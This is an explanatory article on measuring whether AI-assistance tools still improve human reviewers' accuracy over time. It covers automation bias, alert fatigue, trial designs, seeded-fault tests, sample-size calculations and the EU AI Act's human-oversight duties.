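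## How to test whether an oversight tool is still worth using

To find out whether a tool for checking an AI system still improves reviewers' work, their employer has to compare reviewers with equal experience who differ only in whether they have the tool now and whether they had it before. Spot checks after an update show how often the system now fails, but not whether the tool still helps.

One such comparison can't settle which of the three views fits a given tool. The employer needs to measure the tool's immediate effect on both newcomers and people who have worked unaided for a year, to see how much of that effect practice has removed. It also needs to measure the habituation and skilling effects, to see whether the tool has changed its users. The answer can differ from tool to tool, and the same tool can lose half its value to practice while also weakening its users' own skill.

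### Three common comparisons that mislead

Wang and Baiocchi work out what a trial would measure if users' habits change in one of three ways. The earlier example of an algorithm that is right in 90% of yes-or-no cases can be extended to show the results. A reviewer who can't see its recommendations happens to agree with 60% of them, whether or not they are right, so she decides correctly in 58% of cases. Once she can see them, one of these things happens:

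- Growing automation bias: she agrees with 70% of recommendations at first and 80% after long use, whether or not they are right.
- Alert fatigue: she agrees with 80% at first, but each wrong recommendation makes her less willing to follow the next, and she ends up agreeing with 70%.
- Gradual calibration: she agrees with 70% at first, and ends up agreeing with 80% of the right recommendations and 60% of the wrong ones.

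| Pattern | Gain in accuracy at first use | Gain after long use | Gain measured by randomising each case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing automation bias | 8 points | 16 points | 12 points |
| Alert fatigue | 16 points | 8 points | 12 points |
| Gradual calibration | 8 points | 18 points | 13 points |

A one-session trial measures a tool's gain at first use. If the rows were three rival tools, the one that people later learn to ignore would score highest in such a trial.

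In a case-by-case trial, a computer decides at random whether to show the recommendation for each case. This looks fairer, because every reviewer works both with and without the tool. But she sees only half of the recommendations, so her habits change only half as much as they would in normal use. The trial gives 12 points for both automation bias and alert fatigue, although the tool's value doubles in one and halves in the other. In both, the error in the long run is

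**measured gain − true gain = −(1 − p) × (2a − 1) × g**

where p is the share of cases with the tool, a is the algorithm's accuracy and g is the change in agreement from first use to long use. With automation bias, this is −0.5 × 0.8 × 10 = −4 points. With alert fatigue, g is negative and the trial overstates the gain by 4 points.

These models also assume that using the tool doesn't change how people work without it. If it does, the unassisted cases are a poor comparison too, which was the problem with the Colorado child-protection trial.

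A before-and-after comparison can last long enough for habits to form, but it doesn't separate the tool's effect from the effects of other changes. The unaided fact-checkers in the Google DeepMind study improved by 7.6 points between the first wave and the third. An employer who had introduced a useless tool between those waves could have seen the same improvement and kept the tool as a result.

Such designs are common. Wang and Baiocchi used Elicit, an AI tool for literature reviews, to find the 274 trials in their review, searching for work published between January 2023 and June 2026. Every trial had people use an algorithm more than once, but only 51 dealt with changing behaviour. In 124 trials, each person stayed in the same group throughout, and 52 trials randomised individual decisions. Another 21 had people do each task without help and then again with it, so some of the gain could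 come from seeing the case a second time. Three-quarters of the trials took place in a laboratory or used hypothetical cases, and half had people make 28 decisions or fewer. The count of 51 is approximate because one person checked Elicit's classifications and corrected 36 of them on this point.

### The stepped double wedge design

Hospitals use stepped wedge trials, in which everyone eventually gets a treatment but starts at a randomly chosen time. Wang and Baiocchi's stepped double wedge adds people who start with the tool and lose it at different times, and others who always or never have it. Their formula for group sizes is meant to keep the error small even in the worst case. For 60 reviewers over four months, it gives about 9 who always have the tool, 11 who never do, 24 who start in month 2, 3 or 4, and 16 who stop in one of those months.

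Each month then provides a separate estimate of all four effects:

| Effect | Who is compared | People in month 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | Those starting this month, against those who have not had the tool | 9 against 11 |
| Habituation | Those who have had it every month, against those starting this month | 9 against 9 |
| Global | Those who have had it every month, against those who have not had it | 9 against 11 |
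| Skilling | Those stopping this month, against those who have not had it | 6 against 11 |

Comparing people who have had the tool every month with those stopping this month also gives the withdrawal loss.

By month 4, only 20 of the 60 reviewers contribute to the estimate of the global effect, whereas all 60 would contribute if half always had the tool and half never did. Wang and Baiocchi suggest this simpler design when there are few decision-makers, but it can't separate the immediate effect from habituation or measure skilling.

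Their design, the double wedge, can be less accurate than case-by-case randomisation, because a biased estimate from a lot of data can be closer to the truth than an unbiased one from a little. They simulated growing automation bias and compared how well the two designs estimated the global effect. If long exposure raised agreement by 20 points, the double wedge was better with about 175 or more decision-makers. It needed about 833 if agreement rose by 10 points, and about 3,678 if it rose by 5. The median trial in their review had 89 decision-makers. A small organisation should therefore choose the double wedge only if it needs to know about habituation or lost skill, which case-by-case randomisation can't measure without assumptions about how habits form.

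The design also depends on several conditions, most importantly that the algorithm stays the same throughout. OpenAI's recent model releases came about nine weeks apart on average, so an organisation running a four-month trial might need its supplier to keep an old version available. If the supplier won't, the results from before and after the update will come from different tools.

The test also requires that people not change their behaviour in advance. A reviewer who knows she will lose the tool next month may start practising without it, which would make the effect of losing it look smaller. If colleagues influence one another's decisions, whole teams or sites have to switch together.

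While the tool is hidden from reviewers, it should still run and record what it would have recommended. Otherwise nobody can tell whether unassisted reviewers were better or worse on the cases the tool gets wrong.

### A test that one organisation can run

A team of a dozen reviewers can't fill all these groups, but it can get much of the same information from ordinary work. The employer could switch the tool off in one session out of five, chosen at random, and tell reviewers only when the session starts. For long-time users, the difference in performance between assisted and unassisted sessions is the withdrawal loss. Because people have the tool most of the time, their habits stay close to normal. In the automation-bias example, with the tool on for 80% of cases, the error would be 1.6 points instead of 4. If the tool protects people from serious harm, somebody else can check the unassisted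 work before it goes out.

The test also needs people who never had the tool, because the withdrawal loss can't show whether the tool made its users better or only dependent on it. The employer could, for example, randomly choose half of its new staff to work without the tool for their first six months. Comparing the two halves at the end gives the global effect at that level of experience. For one session, the employer could then give the tool to the half that went without it and take it away from the other half, which would give the immediate and skilling effects. A small team hires too few people in one year to learn much from this test, but several offices could combine their results.

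Both kinds of session should contain seeded faults, and the employer must remove any that reviewers miss before the work reaches a customer or patient. Reviewers should know that some cases are tests, but not which ones. The faults should resemble those that audits find in real work, because a reviewer may spot an artificial mistake while missing a natural one. They should include some that the tool catches and some that it misses, since a reviewer who has come to rely on the tool will do worst on those it misses. The test should also include outputs known to be good, or a reviewer could score perfectly by rejecting everything.

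*Human review*, part of an audit toolkit from the UK's data protection regulator (the ICO), suggests "mystery shopping" exercises that give reviewers deliberately misleading information to check that their input is meaningful. The ICO also recommends recording when reviewers override an automated decision and what they considered.

Seeded faults only cover mistakes that someone thought of. An employer can look for others by auditing a random sample of approved outputs weeks or months later, when complaints and outcomes have had time to arrive. The auditor shouldn't see the tool's verdict or the reviewer's. If the audits keep finding a type of fault that the seeded set lacks, the next set should include it.

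A test should record reviewers' accuracy and effort separately. Accuracy covers the share of faults caught and the share of good outputs wrongly rejected, and effort covers the time spent, sources opened and tests run. If effort falls by a third while reviewers catch as many seeded faults as before, they have probably learned where to look, and making them slow down would waste their time. If effort falls and they catch fewer faults, they have stopped checking properly. If effort stays high but they catch fewer faults, the faults may have become harder to find, and telling reviewers to concentrate won't help.

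### How many seeded faults the test needs

Suppose reviewers catch 70% of seeded faults without the tool and 80% with it. The usual standard is a test with 80% power at the 5% level. This means that it would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five, and would report a difference only one time in twenty if there were none. If the cases are independent, the number of faults for each condition is about

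**n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.7 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.2] / (0.8 − 0.7)² ≈ 290**

Large differences are much easier to detect. Telling 60% from 80% takes only about 80 faults per condition. With 50 per condition, an estimated difference of 10 points has a margin of error of about 17 points, so a team that found "no significant difference" would have learned very little.

Faults checked by the same reviewer are not independent, because some reviewers are better than others. If separate groups of reviewers work with and without the tool, the number of faults has to be multiplied by

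**1 + (m − 1) × ρ**

where m is the number of seeded faults per reviewer and ρ measures how alike one reviewer's results are. With 20 faults each and a ρ of 0.05, the multiplier is 1.95. Each condition then needs about 570 faults and 29 reviewers, instead of 290 faults and 15 reviewers. More faults can't make up for too few people. With ten reviewers in each condition and the same ρ, the information never exceeds that from 10 / 0.05 = 200 independent faults, however many the employer plants.

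Comparing the same reviewers with and without the tool avoids most of this problem, because differences in their general ability cancel out. But sessions without the tool are less frequent, so it takes longer to collect enough faults from them. If one session in five is run without the tool, the test needs about 200 faults without it and 800 with it. If 12 reviewers each handle 200 outputs a week and one output in 50 contains a seeded fault, that takes about 20 weeks. An AI supplier could release two new versions in that time. A small team that can't stay on one version would do better to look only for large differences, or to run the test jointly with other users of the same tool.

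### Choosing what to do with the tool

| What the test finds | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Long-time users do clearly better than equally experienced people who never had the tool, and no worse on the faults it misses | Keep it |
| Users gain when the tool is right but lose when it is wrong | Show its evidence without its verdict |
| It helps only with some kinds of case, or people ignore it because most of its alerts are false | Use it only on the cases where it helps |
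| The AI alone beats assisted reviewers where its confidence is high, and reviewers beat it elsewhere | Route cases by confidence |
| First-time users do worse with it but long-time users do better | Give people practice before live use |
| It helps, but its users do worse alone than people who never had it | Keep it and schedule regular unaided work |
| Reviewers catch fewer faults the longer they stay on one system, and recover after a change | Rotate them |
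| Long-time users gain nothing on any important kind of case | Withdraw it |

An overall average can lead an employer to the wrong decision. Suppose a tool flags 70% of faults, and unassisted reviewers catch 70% of both the faults it would flag and those it wouldn't. With the tool, they catch 90% of the flagged faults but only 40% of the rest. Their overall catch rate is 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 40% = 75%, so the tool seems to improve it by five percentage points. But reviewers now miss twice as many of the unflagged faults as before. If those are the more harmful ones, the employer should change how people use the tool, perhaps by having them look for faults before they see its flags.

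The fact-checking study is the best example of when to show evidence without a verdict. The study also supports routing, but routing requires measuring one more thing, how accurate the AI is when it works alone.

Wang and Baiocchi suggest regular training sessions if the tool's value declines with long use. Which seeded faults a person misses shows what they need to work on. People who rely too much on the tool miss the faults it misses, and people who ignore it miss faults it flagged.

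An employer can test whether rotating reviewers helps by moving a random half of them to another system for a month, then comparing how many faults each half catches once the first half returns. If those who moved catch no more faults than those who stayed, fatigue was not the problem.

Failing to find a significant gain justifies withdrawing a tool only if the margin of error is narrow enough to rule out a gain that would justify the tool's cost. If users depend on a tool that has no global effect, removing it all at once would lead to more mistakes until their skills recovered. It would be safer to make the unassisted sessions more frequent and wait for users' results in those sessions to improve before removing the tool.

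### When a small average benefit is enough

A tool that barely changes the overall catch rate may still be worth using if it helps catch rare, severe faults. If 500 of every 10,000 outputs are faulty, one of them severely, a tool might raise the chance of catching the severe fault from 50% to 90% and make no difference to the rest. The overall catch rate would rise by less than a tenth of a percentage point, which no realistic test would detect. If using the tool takes an extra minute per output, it takes 10,000 minutes to catch an additional 0.4 severe faults, or 25,000 minutes per fault. The tool is therefore worth keeping if a severe fault does more harm than the loss of 25,000 minutes, about ten weeks of one person's work. Many medical or security errors would easily exceed that threshold.

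To find such a benefit, the employer has to plant severe faults, since an ordinary random audit will almost never include one. About 20 severe faults per condition are enough to tell a 50% catch rate from a 90% one, if the faults are independent and varied enough to represent the real danger.

Staff turnover can also justify a tool that veterans don't need. Suppose the tool adds 8 points to a newcomer's accuracy at first, and this gain falls steadily to zero over a year, averaging 4 points. If 30% of the staff are in their first year, the average gain across all staff is only 1.2 points, but the employer can give the tool to newcomers alone. It should first check what happens to people who learn with the tool and then lose it. If they remain 3 points less accurate than colleagues who learned without it, and stay for another two years, they lose 3 × 2 = 6 point-years of accuracy, which outweighs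 the 4 gained in the first year.

### What the EU AI Act asks of human overseers

For some AI systems, organisations in the European Union will have a legal duty to provide human oversight. The EU's AI Act places its strictest requirements on systems it classes as high-risk. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, the provider must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people responsible must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

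- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware that they may rely on its output too much, which the Act calls automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override its output;
- intervene or stop it safely.

At least two competent people must separately confirm a match from remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, before anyone acts on it. Some uses in policing, migration, border control and asylum are exempt.

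*Article 26* of the Act requires deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system. If they have reason to think it may present a risk when used as instructed, they must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend its use.

Neither article applies yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready (Council of the EU, 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in listed areas such as recruitment, credit, policing and the courts, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that these dates are fixed even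 if the standards are not ready. Systems already on the market by the relevant date come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, though a separate rule covers those meant for public authorities.

The articles don't set a minimum catch rate or require a test of whether oversight works. Making people aware of automation bias may achieve little by itself. The freelancers who checked GPT-4's answers knew that some were wrong, but on average they were no more accurate than GPT-4. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, call the division of responsibility between providers and deployers asymmetric. The provider must make awareness of the bias possible, but the deployer is the one who can plant faults in a reviewer's queue and see whether she finds them.

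Such a test would give a deployer evidence that its overseers are competent, or an early warning that they aren't, but it would need good records. Article 26 requires deployers to keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. Six months of logs would cover a 20-week test of seeded faults, but a deployer would have to keep them longer to compare new staff with the same people a year later.
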